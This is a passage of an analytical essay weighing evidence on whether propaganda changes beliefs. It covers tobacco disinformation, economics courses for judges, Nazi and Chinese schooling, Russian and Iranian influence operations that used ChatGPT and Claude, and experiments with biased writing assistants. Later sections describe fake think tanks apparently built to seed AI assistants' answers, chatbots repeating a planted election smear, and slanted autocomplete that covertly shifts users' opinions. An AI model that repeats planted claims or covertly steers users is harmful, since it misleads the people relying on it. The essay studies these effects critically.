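*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* states that the industry's disinformation led to "significant delays" in addressing the harms of tobacco. The harm the delays caused depends on how long they lasted. Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year and has killed more than 20 million in half a century, according to work by the legal scholars Engstrom and Rabin, reviewed in Jotwell. Those figures include deaths that would have happened even if the companies had told the truth from the start.

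A rough calculation shows how many deaths a delay could cause. Suppose smoking kills 480,000 people a year for a long time, and then deaths decline towards zero. If a campaign delays the start of that decline by one year but doesn't otherwise change it, the country has one extra year at the peak, and the campaign has caused about 480,000 deaths. A one-month delay would cause about 40,000 deaths, and a five-year delay about 2.4 million.

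The calculation assumes that the campaign delayed the whole decline in smoking, but it may have delayed only public belief in the link. Between 1954 and 1971, the share of Americans who believed in the link rose by 32 points, while the smoking rate stayed between 40 and 45 percent. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* notes that cigarette consumption fell by 6 percent in 1954 and then recovered. Sales dropped by 20 percent after the 1964 warning and were back to normal by that summer, according to Popular Science. If people who accepted the danger mostly went on smoking, persuading them a few years earlier would have saved fewer lives than the calculation implies.

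It would still have saved some. *Tobacco harm reduction* reports that 14 percent of American adults were former smokers in 1965, so many people had quit while new smokers kept the overall rate steady. Even if the campaign delayed the decline by only a few weeks, it would have killed tens of thousands of people.

### Delaying a change and causing one

The companies were defending something people already did, an advantage that the CIA and the KGB mostly lacked. In 1944, ten years before the "Frank Statement", 41 percent of Americans smoked. A smoker who could not decide whether to believe the doctors would usually carry on smoking, so the companies only needed to keep people uncertain, which is probably easier than convincing them that cigarettes are safe. Few people were convinced, and the share of Americans who denied the link fell from 29 percent in January 1954 to 17 percent in March 1964.

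A sponsor who wants to create a new norm can't rely on inaction in this way. People who are confused about whether to take up a habit or abandon an institution will mostly go on as before. The tobacco record is therefore reasonable evidence that a well-funded campaign can help delay a change already under way, but it is weak evidence about whether a similar campaign could start one.

The campaign eventually failed even as a defence. By 1990 almost every American accepted that smoking causes lung cancer. *Changes in knowledge of the major harms of tobacco smoking* puts the share at 92.2 percent among smokers across 25 countries. The American smoking rate fell from 43 percent in 1972 to 28 percent in 1989, and Newser reports a recent Gallup figure of 11 percent. Blizzard suggests that restrictions on advertising and on smoking in public places lowered the rate more than education about the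 risks did. This fits the timing, since adolescents began taking up smoking at lower rates only in the 1970s, after the broadcast ban. The companies kept up their campaign throughout, but it could not make up for the loss of television advertising or stop airlines and offices from restricting smoking.

*Social Studies of Science and denialism* describes how later industries copied these methods. This shows that they thought the methods had worked, which is again evidence only of the methods' reputation. They may have been right commercially, because a company defending a profitable product earns money every year it holds out, even if it expects to lose. At the 2004 trial the government asked for $280 billion in past profits, counting only sales since 1971 to people who had started smoking young.

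## Economics courses for judges and ideology taught in schools

The cigarette companies left millions of documents but no good comparison group. Schools and training courses keep dates and attendance lists, so researchers can compare people who took a course with similar people who did not. Sponsors ran the three programmes in this section openly. Companies and foundations paid for economics courses for American judges, the Nazi government taught racial hatred in German schools, and the Chinese government rewrote its politics textbooks.

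These programmes provide some of the best measurements of slow changes in belief. They also suggest a rough upper limit on the effects of covert campaigns, because a hidden sponsor usually can't make people attend lessons or take an exam. The limit isn't strict, because secrecy could make a message more persuasive if people would discount it when they knew its source, and a covert sponsor could fund a similar course, as the CIA funded conferences.

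### The Manne seminars

In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne began running an economics course for US federal judges. He belonged to the law and economics movement, whose members assess legal rules by their costs and benefits. Suppose a $1,000 fence would remove a 1 in 100 chance of an injury that does $50,000 of harm. The expected loss is $500, so on this view a landowner who doesn't build the fence isn't negligent. Many of the movement's early scholars also criticised labour and environmental regulation, and argued that severe penalties could deter crime when criminals were unlikely to be caught.

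Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) studied the course's effect on judges' decisions in *Ideas Have Consequences*. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended, and almost half had by the time the program ended in the late 1990s. The course lasted two to three weeks, with classes six days a week that sometimes ran past 10 p.m. The lecturers included Milton Friedman on the right and Paul Samuelson on the left, but a regular instructor recalled that Manne confined the liberal economists to topics they knew little about.

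The funding was no secret. In January 1980 the *Washington Post* reported that big corporations were paying for the seminars, and that the 105 donors almost always had a case before some federal judge. The organisers paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel. Manne later recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each, in letters that discussed antitrust law at length. Ten paid within weeks, and the eleventh paid soon after.

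Henry Butler, a later director, told the judges that if they were doing their job properly, few of their cases should turn out differently because of the course. The organisers' 1982 annual report, however, quoted an appeals judge who felt the course had left them better able to decide half of the cases from the past six months.

### Separating the course from the judges who chose it

Judges applied for the course themselves. Ash and colleagues found that, even before the course, those who attended ruled differently from those who never did, and the two groups' rulings were changing at different rates. They therefore compared only judges who attended at some point, measuring how each judge's decisions changed afterwards relative to those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. The same method could compare early and late joiners of the Congress for Cultural Freedom.

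Which judges took the course first depended partly on chance. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, and the organisers admitted judges in the order they applied and moved later applicants to the next session. Courts also assign most cases at random, so judges on the same court in the same year should have faced similar cases.

The data covered about 200,000 appeals decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal cases from 1992 to 2003. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors. If a range includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

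| Outcome | Change after the course | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in opinions, within six years | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Economics language, all years | +0.03 standard deviations | −0.16 to 0.21 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies, within six years | +15.7 points | 2.6 to 28.8 |
| Votes against these agencies, all years | +17.2 points | 7.8 to 26.6 |
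| Conservative votes in economic cases, within six years | +30.4 points | 4.9 to 55.9 |
| Conservative votes in economic cases, all years | +5.1 points | −8.6 to 18.8 |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | +6.1 points | 0.6 to 11.6 |

Ash and colleagues scored how close the language of each opinion was to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs", using a program that learns which words appear in similar contexts. The course's effect on this score was largest before 1987, at almost half a standard deviation, and faded over time. The effect is no longer statistically significant when the comparison group includes judges who never attended, probably because they were learning economics elsewhere. If so, legal language would have changed anyway, and the course mostly led its students to adopt the change earlier.

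The ideas may not have spread far beyond the judges who took the courses, either. In an early draft of *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) reported that judges picked up economics language from colleagues who had attended. In the later version, they found little evidence of such spillovers.

The change in sentencing is more surprising, because criminal law was a small part of the course. Prison sentences rose by 8 points for non-drug crimes and about 5 points for drug crimes, and only the first increase was statistically significant. Ash and colleagues connect the smaller increase for drug crimes to Friedman, who argued in his lectures for legalising drugs, but the gap between the two estimates is well within the margin of error. Antitrust, the subject Manne had used to raise money, yielded only about 100 usable cases, too few to show whether the donors got what they wanted.

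Judges who were already turning against regulation might have applied for that reason, and their rulings would then have changed even without the course. Two findings count against this explanation. The party of the president who appointed a judge did not predict which year the judge attended, and the results are similar for the years when the course was full. But judges' votes against the agencies were already shifting in the three years before they attended. That earlier shift disappears under several reasonable adjustments, though Ash and colleagues accept that they can't rule this explanation out. The effects on language and agency votes also disappear if each case is weighted equally, rather than each year a judge served. The course probably did change how judges wrote and ruled for a few years, but the size of the change is less certain than the ranges in the table suggest.

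Ash and colleagues also estimate that the course could account for 10 percent of the rise in judicial conservatism. They multiply the 5.1-point increase by the 40 percent of appeals judges who attended, which gives about 2 points out of a 20-point rise between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. The same calculation with the two ends of the range around the 5.1-point estimate gives minus 17 percent and plus 38 percent, so the 10 percent figure means little.

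### Antisemitism among Germans who grew up under the Nazis

This method can't show whether the course had a lasting effect, because the judges used for comparison eventually took it too. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for effects of Nazi schooling half a century after it ended. Between 1933 and 1945, German schools taught racial ideology across the whole curriculum. Young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race.

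Voigtländer and Voth used national surveys from 1996 and 2006, in which about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities answered questions about Jews on a seven-point scale. They defined committed antisemites as people who gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10 percent of Germans born in the 1930s met this definition, more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s.

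People born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be committed antisemites, after adjusting for education, sex and other characteristics. The share among everyone else was 3.6 percent. The 1930s group's average answer across all seven questions was only 0.35 points more hostile. Nazi rule therefore seems to have shifted typical opinion modestly while more than doubling the number of extremists.

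People born in the 1920s were older still but included fewer committed antisemites, so old age doesn't explain the result. Their smaller number of committed antisemites needs its own explanation, because they had also grown up under the Nazis. Their views were unusually hostile on average, but the men were no more likely than normal to be extremists. Voigtländer and Voth argue that many of the most fanatical young men had died in the war, and they found that fewer men of this age survived in places with more antisemitic activity.

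The study has no comparison group of Germans the same age who did not live under Nazi rule. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat, and the youngest, who were six when the war ended, had hardly been to a Nazi school. But the effect was larger in places where antisemitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912, a pattern that wartime hardship alone would not obviously produce. The estimates imply that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of committed antisemitism by about 5 percentage points where those parties had won no votes, and by about 8 where they had averaged 10 percent of the vote.

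The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town made no measurable difference to the effect. Voigtländer and Voth infer by elimination that schools and youth organisations probably mattered most. Schools and the Hitler Youth operated everywhere, so the study could not compare places with and without them.

No comparable survey measured these children's views in 1945, so nobody can calculate how much of the effect lasted. But part of it remained more than fifty years after the regime fell, and it may have reached later generations. In towns where the 1930s group was especially extreme, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were also more antisemitic. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) had already found evidence that parents passed such attitudes to their children.

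### China's new politics textbooks

China's government accidentally created a better comparison when it introduced new high school politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010, because provinces switched in different years. Students who entered high school just after the switch used the new books for three years, while those one year ahead kept the old ones. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates in 2013, up to four years after they had left school. It compared neighbouring year groups within each province, then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces that did not switch that year.

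The government said openly that it wanted to shape students' beliefs. The new books stressed the rule of law and warned that unregulated markets cause chaos and inequality. The word "election" appeared 120 times, up from twice in the old books, but the text said that only participation under Communist Party leadership was orderly.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery was less common. They considered China more democratic, but were warier of unrestricted democracy and free markets. Most of these shifts were between 10 and 20 percent of a standard deviation, enough to move a student with the median opinion to about the 54th to 58th percentile. The median persuasion rate across the questions was 8 percent, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20 percent. Cantoni and colleagues consider this large compared with the effects of media.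 They cite 3 to 8 percent for Fox News, which is lower than DellaVigna and Gentzkow's estimate of 11.6 percent.

A survey can't fully separate what students thought from what they had learned was safe to say. Some evidence suggests that students weren't just giving answers the government liked. Cantoni and colleagues avoided questions that resembled exam questions, and many students answered critically, with around two thirds rating their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5. Trust in banks, foreign investors and other non-government bodies did not change, so the new books did not just make students more agreeable.

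Only 18.6 percent of the university's undergraduates replied. A follow-up survey of 347 students who had not replied the first time found effects in the same direction on 8 of 12 topics.

Several of the government's aims failed. The new books did not measurably strengthen national identity or change how often students worked with ethnic minorities. Attitudes to the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction to the one intended, perhaps because students thought protecting the environment would slow economic growth, another of the government's aims. Political activity such as voting did not clearly change, although students had few opportunities for it. The only change in behaviour was that fewer students had bought stocks or bonds.

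### Captive audiences, authority and time

In all three cases the audience was captive to some degree. German and Chinese pupils had to attend, and the Chinese university entrance exam tested the textbooks' contents. The judges volunteered but spent most of their waking hours in class. *Encounter*'s readers, by contrast, could stop reading whenever they liked.

Ash and colleagues suggest that economics persuaded judges because respected academics taught it as a general way of thinking, without telling judges how to rule. Openly promoting the donors' interests would probably have failed with such a sceptical audience. Some people may come to trust AI assistants in a similar way, although, unlike students, they aren't tested on the answers.

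Long exposure probably helps, but the judges' course shows that it isn't essential. German children lived under Nazi rule for up to twelve years and Chinese students used the new books for three, while the judges had at most three weeks of classes, followed by mailings and invitations to further events. Some audiences also had access to competing information. The Nazis suppressed opposing views, but Chinese students could find other opinions online and knew that the party influenced their lessons. A lack of competing ideas may still have helped the judges' course, which changed their language most when economics was new to the courts.

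The judges were also influential. There are only about 860 federal appeals and trial judges. Between 1976 and 2005, the appeals judges who had taken the course voted in 84,286 cases and wrote the lead opinion in 28,720, and other judges cited those opinions more than 300,000 times. Like the legislators whom the cigarette companies lobbied, they were worth a sponsor's money because a small group had wide influence.

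### Where official teaching failed

Most attempts at indoctrination may have had less effect than these. Voigtländer and Voth note that earlier studies had typically found few systematic effects. Teaching can also backfire, as Vasiliki Fouka found for early twentieth-century American policies to assimilate German-Americans.

The communist governments of Eastern Europe had nearly every advantage described above. For about forty years they controlled schools, exams, youth organisations and the domestic press. But in Poland's partly free election of June 1989, the opposition won every lower-house seat it was allowed to contest and 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. In East Germany's first free election, in March 1990, the former ruling party won about 16 percent of the vote.

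One explanation is that the East German lessons contradicted what pupils saw for themselves, such as empty shops and officials with privileges. Chinese students, who grew up during rapid economic growth, had more reason to believe that their government was competent. The results from Nazi Germany also fit this explanation, because Nazi teaching worked best where it agreed with what local people already thought. Competing information from abroad is a less likely explanation, since West German television seems to have made young East Germans more supportive of the regime.

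However, people can vote against a party and still believe some of what it taught. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that years after reunification, East Germans were still more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people's welfare. Schools can't explain all of that difference, because East Germans had also grown up with jobs, housing and childcare that the state provided.

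## Online influence operations, from Russian trolls to AI-written fronts

Social media users can scroll past a post in a second, and an influence campaign competes for their attention with friends, celebrities and the news. The best-known such campaign came from the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company financed by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Its employees, often called trolls, ran thousands of social media accounts, many in the names of invented Americans. In May 2016 two of its Facebook pages called rival demonstrations at the same Islamic centre in Houston, one against Islam and one in its defence, and real people came to both.

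Facebook later estimated that as many as 126 million people may have received the agency's posts between 2015 and 2017. This figure measures only reach, and it counts anyone whose feed contained even one of the posts, whether or not they read it. People still often cite it as a sign that the trolls helped decide the 2016 US presidential election.

### Two studies of American Twitter users

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign. They also collected posts from the accounts those people followed to estimate how many Russian troll posts had appeared in each person's feed. One percent of the users, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent.

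In the last month of the campaign, the users received an average of about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. If exposure was as concentrated in that month as it was overall, the least exposed 90 percent averaged about one Russian post every eleven days. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in users' political opinions, their sense of how polarised the country was, or their vote.

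In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) followed 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users for a month in late 2017. They compared people who had interacted with the agency's accounts, for example by liking or sharing a post, with similar people who had not. Interacting made no substantial difference to any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The people who interacted tended to use Twitter heavily, care a lot about politics and follow others who shared their views, so they were probably among the hardest Americans to persuade. Similarly, in the 2016 study, strong Republicans received far more of the posts than anyone else, and most of them would have voted for Donald Trump anyway.

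Neither study assigned exposure at random, and both covered only Twitter, although the agency was also very active on Facebook and Instagram. They also left out Russian military intelligence's theft of Democratic Party emails, which American newspapers covered for weeks. Neither study could measure whether the later uproar about the trolls made Americans trust their elections less.

The surveys could also have missed very small effects. Trump won by about 78,000 votes across three states, less than one percentage point in each. If half of a 1,500-person sample had seen Russian posts and half had not, a simple comparison of how the halves voted would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces the error, but probably not enough to rule out a shift of half a point. Such a shift still looks unlikely. A tenth of Twitter users received nearly all of the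 posts, so moving all users by half a point overall would have required a net shift of about 5 points in that group.

The studies are therefore good evidence against a large, quick effect through Twitter. They provide much less evidence about a slow one, because even the longer study covered only a few months.

### More content, but the same trouble finding readers

In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown University, Stanford and OpenAI predicted that language models would make influence operations cheaper, larger and more convincing. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* described several groups that had used its models and concluded that none seemed to have gained meaningfully more engagement or reach as a result. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and was by then an investigator at OpenAI, explained in an interview carried by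 Michigan Public (2024) that AI can write and translate posts, but operators still have to get them in front of people in a way that seems credible.

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, November 2025) reviewed influence operations for Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. It found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, but their quality stayed low and few real users engaged with them. CopyCop, a Russian-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and its operators sometimes left instructions to the AI in the published articles. A network very likely based in China passed off articles from Chinese state television as independent news, but left the broadcaster's logo on some of the pictures.

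A campaign can get many views but very little engagement. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels promoting China, had made more than 4,500 videos by 2023 and collected 120 million views. But Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say it failed to attract organic engagement, meaning reactions from real users who found the videos for themselves. A view may come from an automated account or from someone who leaves after a few seconds, so the total is a poor measure even of how many people the videos reached.

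Crude articles may still persuade the people who read them. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI tools. Afterwards, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

This is stronger evidence than an engagement count because it measures how readers responded. But the researchers chose the articles and showed them to people, whereas operators find reaching readers the hardest step. If a site doubles its output and the same 5,000 people read the same number of articles as before, its total influence hardly changes. A before-and-after comparison of one site also cannot show that AI caused all the extra output, because a sponsor that buys new tools may be spending more on staff too.

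### A Russian front with real researchers

The operators of the most successful recent operation used AI mainly to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, announced that the company had banned the group of Russian ChatGPT accounts behind the operation, which it named Dark Clark. The operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics there, particularly in Argentina and Bolivia.

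Those reports revealed a front organisation called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, writes that the center posed as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Its supposed head, Mia Clark, did not exist. OpenAI concluded that the operators ran the center themselves because they discussed pay scales and whom to hire and fire. The Latin Americans who worked for it apparently did not know that their employer was Russian, and they did their research in good faith. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, counts more than 60 articles, many of them original.

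These employees were unwitting participants, like many of the writers the CIA paid through the Congress for Cultural Freedom. It isn't obvious what Moscow gained from honest research about India. The operators may have been building a reputation to use later, though they may also have wanted something impressive to put in their reports.

The same group also spread cruder fakes. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, it circulated a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released another in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it. Like the Soviet jamming of Western radio, the denial shows what officials feared but not how many people believed the recording.

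The operation's greatest success was in Peru. Posing as the regional education authority, the operators wrote to schools in Lima from a fake address and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian independence movement around the Second World War, and many Poles revile him because his followers killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news site then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring entry to Poland for people who profess support for Bandera.

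OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on the six-category Breakout Scale, the highest rating it had ever given. The politician's reaction seems to have decided the rating. That reaction is evidence of reach, but a far-right Polish politician probably disliked Bandera already. The letters changed what at least one school did, but the school was following what looked like an official instruction and didn't need to be persuaded. No one appears to have measured whether Peruvians or Poles thought worse of Ukraine afterwards.

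OpenAI also caught the operators taking credit for events they had nothing to do with, so it warned against accepting their reports at face value. For some claims, it is hard to tell whether the credit was deserved. According to Lautman, the operators said they were behind a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had previously linked that story to Politology, a successor to Prigozhin's network. OpenAI suspects the operators belonged to Politology but could not establish it. If they did, their claim may have been true. ChatGPT made the operators' reports easier to write, but they are unreliable in the same way as the KGB's and the Social Design Agency's.

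About six weeks earlier, OpenAI had exposed a shoddier front, the International Burke Institute, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The institute claimed to be a community of experts in Israel and listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among them. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled from its website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and disparaged Western countries. The operation used ChatGPT to write social media posts advertising this material, but most of them got few views. Its Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

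OpenAI put this operation at the lower end of Category 3 and argued that the institution mattered more than its small audience, because the operators could have built on it. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's centre on foreign influence, agrees in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. She adds that, according to Meta, the operators tried to place invented research papers on real academic websites. The institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings. A convincing front could help a patient sponsor, but this one's future influence is a guess, and any expert who noticed their own name on its website could easily expose it.

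### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian operation in the October report relied on AI much more for its content. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles, about six a month, in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

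Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and co-wrote *Generative propaganda*, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years ago. Some of the outlets were easy to publish in, however. One invented author posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can join and staff do not review posts beforehand. Others had to get past an editor. The British-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors.

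The same operators also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years and found that those that got their material into established outlets tended to reach more people than those that depended on fake accounts.

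This makes sense because an outlet already has readers who trust it. The KGB also spread the AIDS story this way. But part of the gap may come from the operators, since people who can get an article past an editor are probably better at the rest of the job.

An article in an established outlet may also change fewer minds than its readership suggests, because editors mostly accept articles that suit their readers, many of whom will already agree. If an editor had rejected an Iranian article, something else would have filled the space, perhaps a sincere piece by a real writer with similar opinions. To estimate the campaign's effect, researchers would have to compare the planted article with whatever would have replaced it. Johnson reports that the stories often drew few comments or reactions, which doesn't suggest a strong response.

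### What AI companies can and cannot see

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* in September 2026. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations. According to a news story on the website of the Florida radio station WDBO, there were nine influence cases, from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people, then used them to push one political view for a week. The number of accounts measures only output, and a week is far too short for a campaign to change a norm.

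Some other uses in Anthropic's report were closer to planning. Renée DiResta, a researcher on online propaganda, describes several in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). Claude helped Iranian state propagandists write down the principles behind their campaigns and organise the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to write articles. Overall, she thinks AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether the campaigns affect public opinion is still an open question.

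The first half of that assessment is now well supported. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy saw little improvement in quality in 2025, but the Iranian articles were good enough for real editors. The evidence on the second half has barely changed since the studies of the Internet Research Agency. Wack and colleagues tested readers' reactions to individual articles, while the company reports of 2026 give numbers of accounts, articles, followers and official responses. None of these measures can show that a population's opinion changed.

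The reports also describe a skewed sample. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. OpenAI found the Social Research Center because the center's managers used ChatGPT for paperwork, which a more careful group would have kept off an American company's servers. AI companies also see little of operators who run models on their own computers.

Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that collects people's social media profiles and creates artificial personas that adapt their messages to each audience, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained the documents. GoLaxy reportedly used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that is freely available, so nobody can cut off access by banning an account. According to the documents, GoLaxy used its personas before Taiwan's 2024 election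 and to answer critics of Hong Kong's national security law. It had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

If the documents are accurate, GoLaxy was working towards the swarms of AI personas that some researchers forecast. But the company denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents, which may include exaggerated sales material. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign as sophisticated as the documents describe. The leak is evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do, but it does not reliably show whom the personas reached, and it contains no evidence on whether they changed anyone's vote in Taiwan.

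Most of these operations are also young. The Iranian articles appeared over about fifteen months, and the Burke Institute's website was eighteen months old when OpenAI exposed it. The CIA, by contrast, funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom for sixteen years. Even with perfect data, it would be too early to tell whether a front that uses AI can shift a culture's values.

### Planted claims that chatbots repeat

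Chatbots can also spread a false story that other people have planted. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared on X. It falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, also by Brandt, reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russian-linked group that in 2024 had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president.

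The next morning NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation when asked about it. AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, was also repeating it and citing pages that did not mention the matter. Brandt blames what researchers call a data void. A new rumour may be the only material online about its subject for several hours, until journalists have checked it, so a chatbot that searches the web will find the rumour and nothing to contradict it.

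Brandt argues that a chatbot gives a planted claim the authority of an answer, which helps the claim reach more people than a social media post could. The added authority is plausible, but the case doesn't establish the wider reach. NewsGuard's test shows that the chatbots would repeat the claim to people who asked, but not how many voters asked during those hours. Many of those who did had presumably heard the rumour already. For them the chatbot would have confirmed the rumour, which might matter more than reach if it turned doubt into belief. Measuring that effect would require comparing voters who got the false answer with voters who asked the same question and got an accurate one.

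It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots or simply benefited from them, but another recent operation published reports that were apparently meant to influence AI assistants and search engines. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm created while working for the Israeli government. The institute published more than 100 reports in little over a week, none with a named author.

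A front like this needs hardly any human readers, because an assistant that treats its reports as a source can pass their claims to people who have never heard of the institute. Data voids about breaking news usually close within days, once reporters cover the story, but an obscure policy question may attract so little other writing that a planted report goes unchallenged for years. Outsiders could test whether the reports change an assistant's answers by asking it the same policy questions with and without access to the institute's pages. This wouldn't show whether the answers influence people's opinions.

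## Writing assistants and chatbots that lean to one side

A biased assistant is a chatbot or writing tool whose output favours one side of a question, by design or by accident. It already has users who come to it for help, whereas the people behind invented journalists and fake think tanks had to find an audience. Researchers have run two kinds of experiment to test whether such assistants change their users' opinions. In the first, people wrote essays with a tool that offered slanted suggestions, which is close to the feared case of an influence too slight to notice. In the second, a chatbot argued openly for one side. Most of the evidence on how long the effects last comes from the second kind.

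### Slanted suggestions in a writing tool

In two online experiments, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) asked 2,582 people to write short essays on public issues (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Many of them used a tool that suggested how to continue their sentences as they typed, as email programs do. Each suggestion was about 24 words long, and pressing the tab key added it to the essay. The researchers had instructed the language model behind the tool to favour one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a writer who began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view". The tool suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment.

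In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some of them with AI autocomplete suggestions that favoured the tests. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about tests with unrelated ones to hide its purpose. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who had used the tool were nearly half a point closer to the suggested position on a five-point scale (about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100) than people who had written unaided.

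Some participants read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without the tool. The list moved their opinions less than the tool did, so new information alone does not explain the tool's effect. About 30 percent of the tool's users accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions were also closer to the tool's position than those of unaided writers. Reading the suggestions may be enough to shift opinions. But these users chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may have differed from the unaided writers in other ways.

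For the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks beforehand, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with the tool again moved towards its position, while those who wrote unaided did not.

Few of them noticed. Roughly three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most disagreed that the tool had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped".

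Naaman also told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election, but the experiments don't show that a writing tool could do this. People answered the survey straight after writing, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted even a week, and the researchers measured opinions rather than votes. They also told the model to take a side, and an ordinary assistant probably leans less strongly.

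### Why the writers felt in control

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how such suggestions influence writers. They interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar tool to write about whether social media is good for society, and showed each a replay of their session. They also analysed records of 1,291 earlier sessions on the same question, in which writers had a tool favourable to social media, a critical one or none.

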